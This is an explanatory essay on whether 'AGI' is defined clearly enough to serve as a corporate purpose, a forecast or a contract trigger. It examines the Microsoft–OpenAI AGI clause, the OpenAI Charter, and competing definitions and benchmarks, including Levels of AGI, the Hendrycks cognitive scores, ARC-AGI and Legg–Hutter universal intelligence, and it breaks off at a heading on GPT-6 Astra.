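# Is artificial general intelligence a clear enough target for boards and companies to steer by?

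## What it means to steer by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with broad abilities at or above human level. Researchers disagree over how broad the abilities must be and which humans to compare them with, and some doubt that the term refers to anything definite. Companies have adopted it anyway, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote it into its mission. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) counts Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the other developers that circulate definitions fitted to their own plans.

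OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, went further and tied revenue and technology rights to AGI. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Under the terms announced in October 2025 in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and the two companies' revenue-sharing agreement ran until a panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. The announcement did not define AGI or give a test for it. The contract did define it, but the companies kept the definition private, and they do not seem to have had the same event in mind. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the real test would be 10 percent annual growth in the world economy, as The Decoder reported.

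In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026). They are capped at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (Reuters, 2026). The cap gives some idea of how much money had depended on AGI, an event that nobody outside the two firms had the means to recognise.

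A term can be too unclear for a contract like that and still be clear enough for other work.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that fully automated military production would make arms races unstable, because a rival that started building a few hours late might never catch up. Gubrud described advanced AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems had to be able to replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

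Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to popularise the phrase, explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* how he came to use it without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title less provocative than "Real AI". They passed over "strong AI", partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different idea, about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years afterwards.

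Goertzel was lukewarm about the new name too. Goertzel points out that no real system is fully general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is outside some abstract mathematics. Legg helped collect more than seventy definitions of it. These problems mattered little at the time. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) describes AGI in those years as a term that a small group rallied around because they wanted the field to attempt thinking machines again. They expected machines to pass the human level and keep going, so they had little reason to care exactly where that level lay, and Goertzel told Musser it was "an arbitrary point".

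OpenAI needed the term for a different purpose. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's definition, this one is about doing what people do, but it doesn't mention brains or general knowledge. It also adds a comparison with human performance that someone might one day have to measure.

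### Purpose, forecast and trigger

A company can steer by AGI in at least three ways, and OpenAI managed all of them on the single page of the Charter.

AGI can serve as a purpose that helps people choose between projects and turn some down. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. A purpose like this can guide work for decades without anyone announcing that AGI has arrived.

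Companies can also base their plans on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A board that expects AGI in five years will probably borrow, hire and buy computing capacity differently from a board that expects it in thirty. The Charter describes the timeline as uncertain and predicts that AI will affect society broadly before AGI arrives.

Finally, AGI can be a trigger that changes what somebody must or may do. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI first. The suggested condition is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this trigger means forecasting the same AGI that figures in the mission, so any doubt about what the word means affects both.

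### The parts of a rule that depends on AGI

A rule that depends on whether AGI has been reached has four parts: a definition of AGI, evidence about whether a system meets it, a person or body with the authority to decide whether it does, and a consequence of that decision. An ordinary speed limit has the same kinds of parts.

| | A speed limit | Microsoft–OpenAI terms, October 2025 | The Charter's pledge to assist a rival |
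|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The number on the sign | In the contract, unpublished | The Charter definition, plus "close", with the two-year odds as a typical case |
| Evidence | A reading from a speed camera | Unpublished | Unstated |
| Decider | A court, if the driver disputes the reading | OpenAI declares AGI, then an expert panel verifies it | Unstated; OpenAI left specifics to case-by-case agreements |
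| Consequence | A fine | Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share end | OpenAI stops competing and starts helping |

People who argue about AGI mostly argue about its definition, but a vague definition can still work, depending on who applies it. Traffic law sets fairly precise speed limits, but it also has vaguer rules against careless driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains that careless driving takes too many forms for any single measurable criterion to cover, so lawmakers accept a vague standard. The standard still works because a court has the authority to apply it and does not stand to gain from the answer.

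The Microsoft agreement originally failed that last condition. Before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. For such cases, Aguilera Briones proposes an audit to establish who wrote the criterion, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check, and who may revise it. On this view, a definition whose author profits from a particular verdict is not necessarily wrong, but it is less fit to serve as a public standard. The 2025 revision addressed the question of who decides by adding the panel, and the 2026 revision removed the consequence of reaching AGI, but neither announcement gave outsiders a definition.

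### Three ways for a word to be unclear

"AGI is ill-defined" can mean several different things, and they call for different repairs.

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. For example, a tenant who agrees to pay rent "biweekly" may owe it twice a week or every two weeks. Each meaning is exact, but the landlord and tenant can sign with different ones in mind and find out only when the rent is due. They can easily prevent this by writing down which meaning applies.

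A word is vague to the extent that a single meaning has borderline cases, according to the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002). The word "bald" is vague when applied to tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to make the difference, yet tyres do go bald. Lawmakers can deal with this by setting a minimum tread depth, which puts nearly every tyre clearly on one side or the other. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a tyre just above it is hardly safer than one just below.

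The remaining kind of unclarity is harder to fix. Two parents can see the same exam results, class sizes and inspection reports and still disagree about whether a school is good, because they disagree about what a school should be good at. More facts about the school may narrow the disagreement without ending it. If the parents must choose one school, they need a fair way to decide. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts that mix description with appraisal in this way "essentially contested". Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" has several features of such a concept, without claiming that it meets all of Gallie's conditions, and predicts that new evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself end the dispute over AGI.

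In the Charter definition, "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous, since it could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most of the wage bill. "Highly autonomous" is vague. A system that works alone for a day and then needs a person to check its direction might or might not qualify. Measuring general intelligence by paid work is also a value judgement, because it leaves out most of what people do for their children and friends.

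This is not yet a reason to give up on the term "AGI", because courts manage to work with words that are also unclear. Alan Durant's *Seeing sense* finds multiple meanings, vagueness and contestability in the law's core vocabulary, including the word "law".

### The three tests

What matters, then, is whether AGI is clear enough for a given use. Three questions bring this out.

1. Shared meaning: do the people who use the term mean the same thing by it?
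2. Verdict: can someone reach a verdict in the cases that arise?
3. Fit: does the verdict track what the rule is there to protect?

The test of shared meaning mainly checks whether the term is ambiguous, although people can also fail it because they weigh abilities differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies and finds that OpenAI focuses on economically valuable work, Google DeepMind on most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft on AGI as a step toward something else. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are wondering whether a machine is conscious. Directors who use the term in these different senses could vote unanimously to pursue AGI while agreeing on very little.

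The verdict test applies only "in the cases that arise", so vagueness does no harm while the borderline cases stay hypothetical. If every car on the road had either new tyres or no tread at all, nobody would need a gauge. With AGI, the borderline cases are products already on sale. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others. Their abilities are also uneven, far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

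People most easily forget the test of fit, because a rule can be clear and still miss its point. An English case from 1951, *Garner v Burr*, shows how a court applies it. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision and held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, because one aim of the regulations was to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage whatever they carry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, the judges were working out what Parliament had done in using the word "vehicle", which they could not learn from a dictionary.

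A precise definition of AGI could still fail to serve its purpose. The 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, a measure that Willison (2026) greets with some incredulity in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A dollar figure is easier to argue about than general intelligence, but whether it fits depends on what the clause was for. It fits rather well if the aim was to see investors paid before their rights lapsed, but profit is a poor proxy if the aim was to keep an extraordinarily powerful technology out of one company's commercial control, since a system might be very powerful and earn little, or earn a great deal from something mundane.

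### Why a trigger needs more precision than a purpose

A fairly rough notion of AGI can be enough for a purpose. Suppose a company wants AGI to benefit everyone and has to decide whether to fund a line of safety research. The answer will often be the same whether AGI means matching an average adult or beating the best expert in every field. If the company has misjudged, the mistake shows up gradually and the board can change course. Nobody gains or loses a right when someone declares that AGI has arrived. The verdict test therefore hardly applies to a purpose, at least until someone asks whether the company has achieved it.

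A purpose can be somewhat vague, but one that would approve any project guides no one, and critics think AGI is close to that. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) classes it as a buzzword, a term that builds consensus around expansive and often vague goals. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should drop it as their overall aim. These objections concern whether people mean the same thing by AGI and whether it is a suitable goal. A company that adopts AGI as its purpose has to answer them, even if it never needs a rule for scoring progress.

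A forecast needs a somewhat more specific target. The event must be defined clearly enough to assign it a probability, and it must be the event that matters to the plan. A firm worried about its payroll should want to know when machines will do its employees' jobs, which may not be when they pass a test of reasoning. But a forecaster can leave borderline cases open, and a planner can revise the estimate next year.

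A trigger leaves much less room for vagueness, because it turns a matter of degree into a yes or no on a particular date. The parties usually want different answers, so each has a reason to read borderline cases in its own favour, and they may start doing so well before the date. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, while some Microsoft executives regarded the clause as "arbitrary and unenforceable". A trigger therefore needs either a definition exact enough to leave little to dispute or a decider whose verdict both sides will accept even when they dislike it.

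OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival has neither. It would oblige the company to stop competing just when winning looked most valuable, based on an estimate of another project's chances. The Charter does not name anyone to make that estimate.

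## The main definitions and what each one measures

The Charter definition has many rivals, none of them generally accepted. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposed tests, including Alan Turing's imitation game and one in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but finds no generally accepted empirical test among them.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the definition covers all tasks, only those humans can do, or only those that matter to us. The main proposals differ so much on these points that they form five families, which measure paid work, performance across many tasks, a profile of mental abilities, speed of learning, and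 success in every environment a computer could simulate.

Turning a definition into a test, which researchers call operationalization, requires choosing a set of tasks and a weight for each (the task distribution), the people to measure the system against (the comparison class), and a rule for turning results into a score. Test conditions also affect the result. Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open how much access and effort each side gets. A person with a search engine and an afternoon to work is much harder to outperform than the same person in an exam hall.

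### Paid work

The idea of judging machines by paid work is older than OpenAI. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid. The Charter definition is looser than Nilsson's because it requires only "most" of the work, but stricter because the systems must outperform people, not just match them. Whoever applies the Charter definition has to decide how to interpret each of its phrases.

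*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, avoids the vagueness of "highly autonomous" by leaving the condition out. Its definition is close to the Charter's but emphasises measurable task performance rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. A system that needs someone to give it each new task might therefore count as AGI under RAND's definition but not under OpenAI's.

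The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" could refer to quality, speed or cost. If a machine writes a slightly worse market report than an analyst does, but in a minute and for a few cents, many firms would buy the machine's report, but it is not obvious that the machine has outperformed the analyst. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. That definition includes cost, while the Charter doesn't specify whether cost counts or which humans to compare with. The standard is higher if the comparison is with the best workers rather than typical ones, or with workers who already use earlier AI.

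On a plain reading, "economically valuable work" includes physical work, because people get paid to lay bricks and lift patients. The economic value of each kind of work also changes over time. If machines take over bookkeeping and its price collapses, bookkeeping becomes a tiny share of the economy's wages, and a system that does it perfectly gets almost no credit. Anyone who wants to score systems against the Charter definition therefore has to fix a baseline year, probably one before machines took over any of the work.

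Whether a system meets the definition can depend on how "most" is measured. In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 15 engineers earn $150,000 each, 15 lawyers earn $120,000, 30 builders earn $45,000 and 40 care workers earn $30,000. A new system outperforms the engineers and lawyers at everything they do but can't do any building or care work. It outperforms 30 percent of the workers, who make up half of the occupations and earn 61 percent of the wages. The system therefore outperforms humans at most of the town's work only if work is measured by wages.

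Counting tasks can give yet another answer. Suppose the system instead beats people at nine out of ten tasks in every occupation, but a person still has to do the tenth. It then outperforms humans at 90 percent of tasks, but not at any complete job.

OpenAI has not published a scoring rule that settles these choices. One way to get a score would be to watch the labour market, and Aguilera Briones treats any verdict under an economic definition as indeterminate until there is evidence of machines substituting for labour. Such evidence would be persuasive, but it would come late, because regulation, contracts or caution may lead a firm to keep employing people long after a machine could do their work. Sarma and colleagues separate capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. Under that distinction, employment figures measure deployment rather than the capability described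 in the Charter.

The alternative is to test systems on samples of paid work, as OpenAI's GDPval benchmark does. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its GPT-6 Astra model, according to EconoTimes (2026). Goldfeder and colleagues think the whole approach fails, and class the Charter definition as "not assessable" because an evaluator would have to keep testing against an ever-growing set of tasks. This seems too strong, because an evaluator could test a random sample of tasks, just as statisticians estimate the price level without pricing every product. But drawing that sample requires a list of work with a weight for each item, so somebody must first decide whether to weight by tasks, jobs or wages.

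### Levels of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the single threshold for AGI with a grid. The paper models the grid on the levels of driving automation, under which a car can be partly self-driving without anyone having to decide whether it "really" drives itself.

The two sides of the grid are performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Morris and colleagues grade what systems can do and ignore how they do it, so a system doesn't have to think like a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that physical abilities add to a system's generality on this scheme but are not required for it.

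The performance levels are percentiles of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise them:

- Competent: at least the 50th percentile
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

Emerging comes below these and is the lowest level for an AI system. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI because it plays Go at the Virtuoso level and does nothing else. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of their time at Emerging AGI, and Aguilera Briones notes that they regarded Competent AGI as the level closest to what most people had previously meant by "AGI".

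The 50th percentile of skilled adults is a higher standard than the performance of an average adult. Most adults can't translate contracts from Japanese at all, so the standard for that task is the median person who does it, who is very good. An evaluator has to decide who counts as skilled for each task, and the standard rises as the group narrows from people who have studied Japanese to people who translate for a living.

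"Most" is ambiguous here too, and the ambiguity matters more than it does in the Charter because current systems perform unevenly across tasks. A system might perform at the 99th percentile on 60 percent of tasks and at the 10th percentile on the rest. If "most" means more than half, this system is a Virtuoso AGI, one level above Expert, but if it means nine tasks in ten, the system is three levels lower, below Competent.

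Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a different complaint, which is that the performance scale is finely graded but generality has only two values, narrow and general. A system that handles five kinds of office work is more general than AlphaGo and less general than a person. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This describes partial progress better, but it replaces one boundary with four, and people would have to agree on each one before writing it into a rule.

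DeepMind rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under a person's control to an agent that acts by itself. OpenAI made autonomy part of its definition, but under DeepMind's scheme an Expert AGI that a hospital used only as an adviser would still be an Expert AGI. Separating capability from autonomy seems sensible for anyone worried about risk, because whoever deploys a system partly decides how much freedom it has.

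*Levels of AGI* has no official list of tasks to test systems on and no table of how skilled adults perform on them. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing attempts at measurement still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or include robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes starting from a taxonomy of mental abilities.

### Ten cognitive domains

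Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already built a measure on such a taxonomy in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. They leave out economic value, pointing out that an iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

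Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and working out which results rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into many narrow ones. The version for machines has ten domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that this version leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the original theory, whose full list includes smell and touch.

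The evaluator gives the system tasks for each narrow ability, many of them adapted from tests for people, and awards up to a fixed number of points for each ability. These points add up to a maximum of ten per domain, and the ten domain scores add up to an AGI score between 0 and 100 percent, where 100 percent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
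|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI and its competitors had released several stronger models.

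The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, which includes remembering today what a user explained yesterday. Both models earned four points for retrieval. All four were for fluency, which means producing ideas and words quickly, and neither model earned any of the four points available for avoiding made-up facts.

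The scores are percentages, but evaluators have some freedom in how they reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they deliberately avoid a fixed set of questions, which would become less useful because developers could train a model on them. They expect people to grade systems by hand and to arrive at somewhat different scores. Those differences would cause problems in a contract, where one side's grader might find 96 percent and the other's 100.

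The weights are also a choice. Each domain gets ten points to reward breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Within the domains, planning and pointer fluency get one point each. A sample task for pointer fluency is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Few people would call the two skills equally important to general intelligence. Changing the weights can change the total substantially. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40 percent equally, GPT-5 would score 74 percent. If the three memory domains got the 20 percent weights instead, it would score 44 percent.

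An evaluator also has to decide whether to count workarounds. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding a model huge amounts of text at once, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, since a long input is an expensive and limited replacement for remembering. The objection has some merit, but people also use notebooks, and we don't consider an engineer less capable for looking up a constant. If users could not tell a workaround from the ability it replaces, it would be hard to justify not counting it.

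The standard is stricter than "well-educated adult" sounds. A full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and many graduates would lose points on calculus, musical judgment or mental rotation. But the standard is still one person. A system does not need the combined knowledge of all experts, so it could score 100 percent and still be unable to do most specialist jobs.

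### From ten scores to one

A system that scores 100 percent in eight domains and 0 percent in the other two has an arithmetic mean of 80 percent, which makes it seem most of the way to AGI.

The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, gives a very different result. A single zero makes the product zero, so this system scores 0 percent, however good it is at everything else. A third approach is to require a pass mark in every domain, and this system fails if that mark is anything above zero.

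A steadier system that scores 80 percent in every domain is a useful comparison. The last row of the table uses a more lenient rule, similar to an earlier one from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. According to the AGI Society, they drew up ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

| Rule | 100% in eight domains, 0% in two | 80% in all ten |
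|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 80% |
| Every domain must reach 75% | Fails | Passes |
| At least eight domains must reach 100% | Passes | Fails |

The two systems have the same arithmetic mean, and the two pass-or-fail rules rank them in opposite orders. Further testing would not settle which system is closer to AGI, because the test results are not in dispute.

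Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, published the main objection to averaging. Adding up scores treats abilities as interchangeable, so that brilliance at mathematics makes up for having no memory. Fourati argues that general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain, much as an engineered system is often only as good as its weakest part. The proposed replacement uses a family of averages:

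Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula is the ordinary arithmetic mean. Lowering p makes weak scores count more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest single score as p falls without limit. Fourati computes the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages them. On this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5 drops from 58 percent to 24 percent. Fourati took the 58 percent figure from work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who now give 57 percent.

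The formula breaks down when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of the human level. With this floor, the system with two zeros gets a geometric mean of 6.3 percent and an overall score of about 28 percent. A floor of one hundredth would raise the geometric mean to about 40 percent. It is uncomfortable that the result depends so heavily on a number that an evaluator picks for mathematical convenience and that doesn't measure anything about the system.

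As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by accident, and results on a test that is hard for machines will tend to be closer to whichever measure gives machines lower scores.

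The argument about weakest parts is better, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. But a strict rule would exclude a blind mathematician, who clearly has general intelligence but would score close to zero in visual processing. So some domains must be more essential than others, perhaps memory and reasoning more than sight and hearing, and neither kind of average can show which ones.

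### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a system can reach almost any level of skill at a given task if developers build in knowledge of the task or give the system enormous amounts of practice. A program that plays perfect chess after ten million games may be unable to learn draughts. Chollet would instead judge a system's intelligence by how little knowledge and practice it needs to become good at something new.

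Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His measure depends on priors (the information about the task that the system starts with), experience (the practice it gets), and generalization difficulty (how far the situations in the final test differ from those in practice). Roughly, a system scores higher for reaching a high level of skill on a test that differs more from its practice, and lower the more priors and experience it needed.

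The formal version separates the learner from what it learns. In a training phase, an "intelligent system" is given situations from a task, gets feedback and produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for that task. In an evaluation phase, the skill program handles new situations on its own. With a chess computer, the finished player is the skill program and the training procedure is the intelligent system, so the definition attributes intelligence to the training procedure.

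Chollet defends comparing machines with humans. People are born with assumptions about the world, so a fair comparison needs machines to start from similar ones. Chollet takes his list of these assumptions from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. Infants expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some of them to pursue goals, have a sense of small numbers, and grasp basic geometry, such as inside and outside. A good test should use only these assumptions and nothing that people learn later, which rules out language, arrows and pictures of cats.

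The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. People spent about 30 seconds on a puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds on one in the second.

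The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has a handful of possible actions, and has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the games it measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes on first meeting a game. For each level, the formula is:

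level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a human needed and a is the number the AI needed. The Foundation caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't have too much effect on the score. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the AI gets 1 percent. If the AI took twice as many actions as the human, it gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a game of five levels. A player that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6 points out of 15, or 40 percent. The final score is the average over all games.

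The Foundation squares the ratio because otherwise an AI that took twice as many actions as the human baseline would get 50 percent, which it thought too generous. To set the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation chose to keep the games that at least two of them finished. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The number h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. An AI that matches this baseline on every level is doing considerably better than the average participant.

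Experience is the hardest thing to control, because nobody outside a company knows exactly what it trained a model on, and practice on thousands of similar puzzles can look like quick learning. The Foundation found a sign of such practice in Google's Gemini 3. While solving one of the older puzzles, the model referred to colours by ARC-AGI's numbers for them, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. For the third version, the Foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

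A model's score can also depend on the software around it, known as a harness. On a variant of one public game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness that researchers had built after studying other public games. On another game it scored 0 percent either way. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses mostly reflect their designers' intelligence and excluded them from its official ranking. But the line between model and harness isn't sharp. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best result was 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its visible notes, and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

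The Foundation would not consider a system AGI even if it scored perfectly. It treats each test as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and plans to write a new test when systems close the gap that the current one measures. This is a reasonable way to run research, but it means that the test has changed twice while the definition has stayed the same. A company that tied a decision to "passing ARC-AGI" would need to name the version.

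### Every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that owed nothing to human beings. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they took "wide" about as far as it can go:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, which means any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
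- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward in each is limited.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
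- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose the formula covered only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that gets full reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 0.125, while an agent that gets half the reward in both scores about 0.078. The specialist scores higher because the formula is a weighted sum, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another, as in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues. The full formula includes infinitely many environments, so a specialist in any single one gains only that environment's weight.

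Weighting by simplicity is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and an agent that has learned to expect simple patterns should do well. It also removes the need to choose tasks one by one. Someone still has to choose the programming language in which to measure program length, and that choice matters a lot for whether the measure is objective.

No one can compute the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, admitted that they would have to address "various practical challenges" before building an effective test on the measure. Later researchers have tried to approximate it. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, for example, generates interactive environments automatically and adapts to agents of different levels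 and speeds.

Goldfeder and colleagues also call the definition infeasible, since no agent with finite resources could be strong in so vast a range of environments. This objection would be serious if the definition required a perfect score, but Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can be useful even if no agent reaches the top. The lack of a threshold for AGI on that scale is a more awkward problem for a board. Setting one would require estimating a human's score, which would bring back the comparison with humans that the measure was designed to avoid.

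### The five families side by side

The table sets out what an evaluator using each family would count and would still have to decide.

| Family | What it counts | Against whom | How to reach a score | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic performance (Charter definition) | Paid work that systems do better than people, with little supervision | Human workers, without saying which | OpenAI has published no rule; an evaluator could sample paid tasks or study labour markets | Tasks, jobs or wages; quality or cost; the baseline year; how much autonomy |
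| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Performance across a range of tasks, with autonomy on a separate scale | Skilled adults, by percentile | Find the highest level that the system reaches on most tasks | The list of tasks; who is skilled; how many tasks are "most" |
| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten domains of mental ability | One highly proficient, well-educated adult | Add up to ten points per domain; 100 percent is AGI | The grader's judgment; the weights; whether strengths offset gaps; workarounds |
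| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | How little practice and built-in knowledge a system needs to learn something new | People meeting the same task for the first time | In ARC-AGI-3, compare numbers of actions with a human baseline and square the ratio | The games; the baseline; the harness; unknown training data; the version of the test |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward in all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Nobody | Compute a weighted sum, which is possible only approximately | The programming language; the approximation; where on the scale to put AGI |

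## Why the same system counts as AGI on one definition and not on another

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Within days, some people who follow the field closely had declared that it was AGI, others that it was not, and others that nobody could tell. Most of them were looking at the same published results.

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI sometimes disagree about the facts, such as whether it can do an accountant's job, and further tests could settle that. Others accept the same facts but apply different definitions, so no test result would settle their disagreement. Some are judging different systems, because "Astra" can mean the model by itself, the model with OpenAI's software around it or, loosely, OpenAI's best system so far.

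### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

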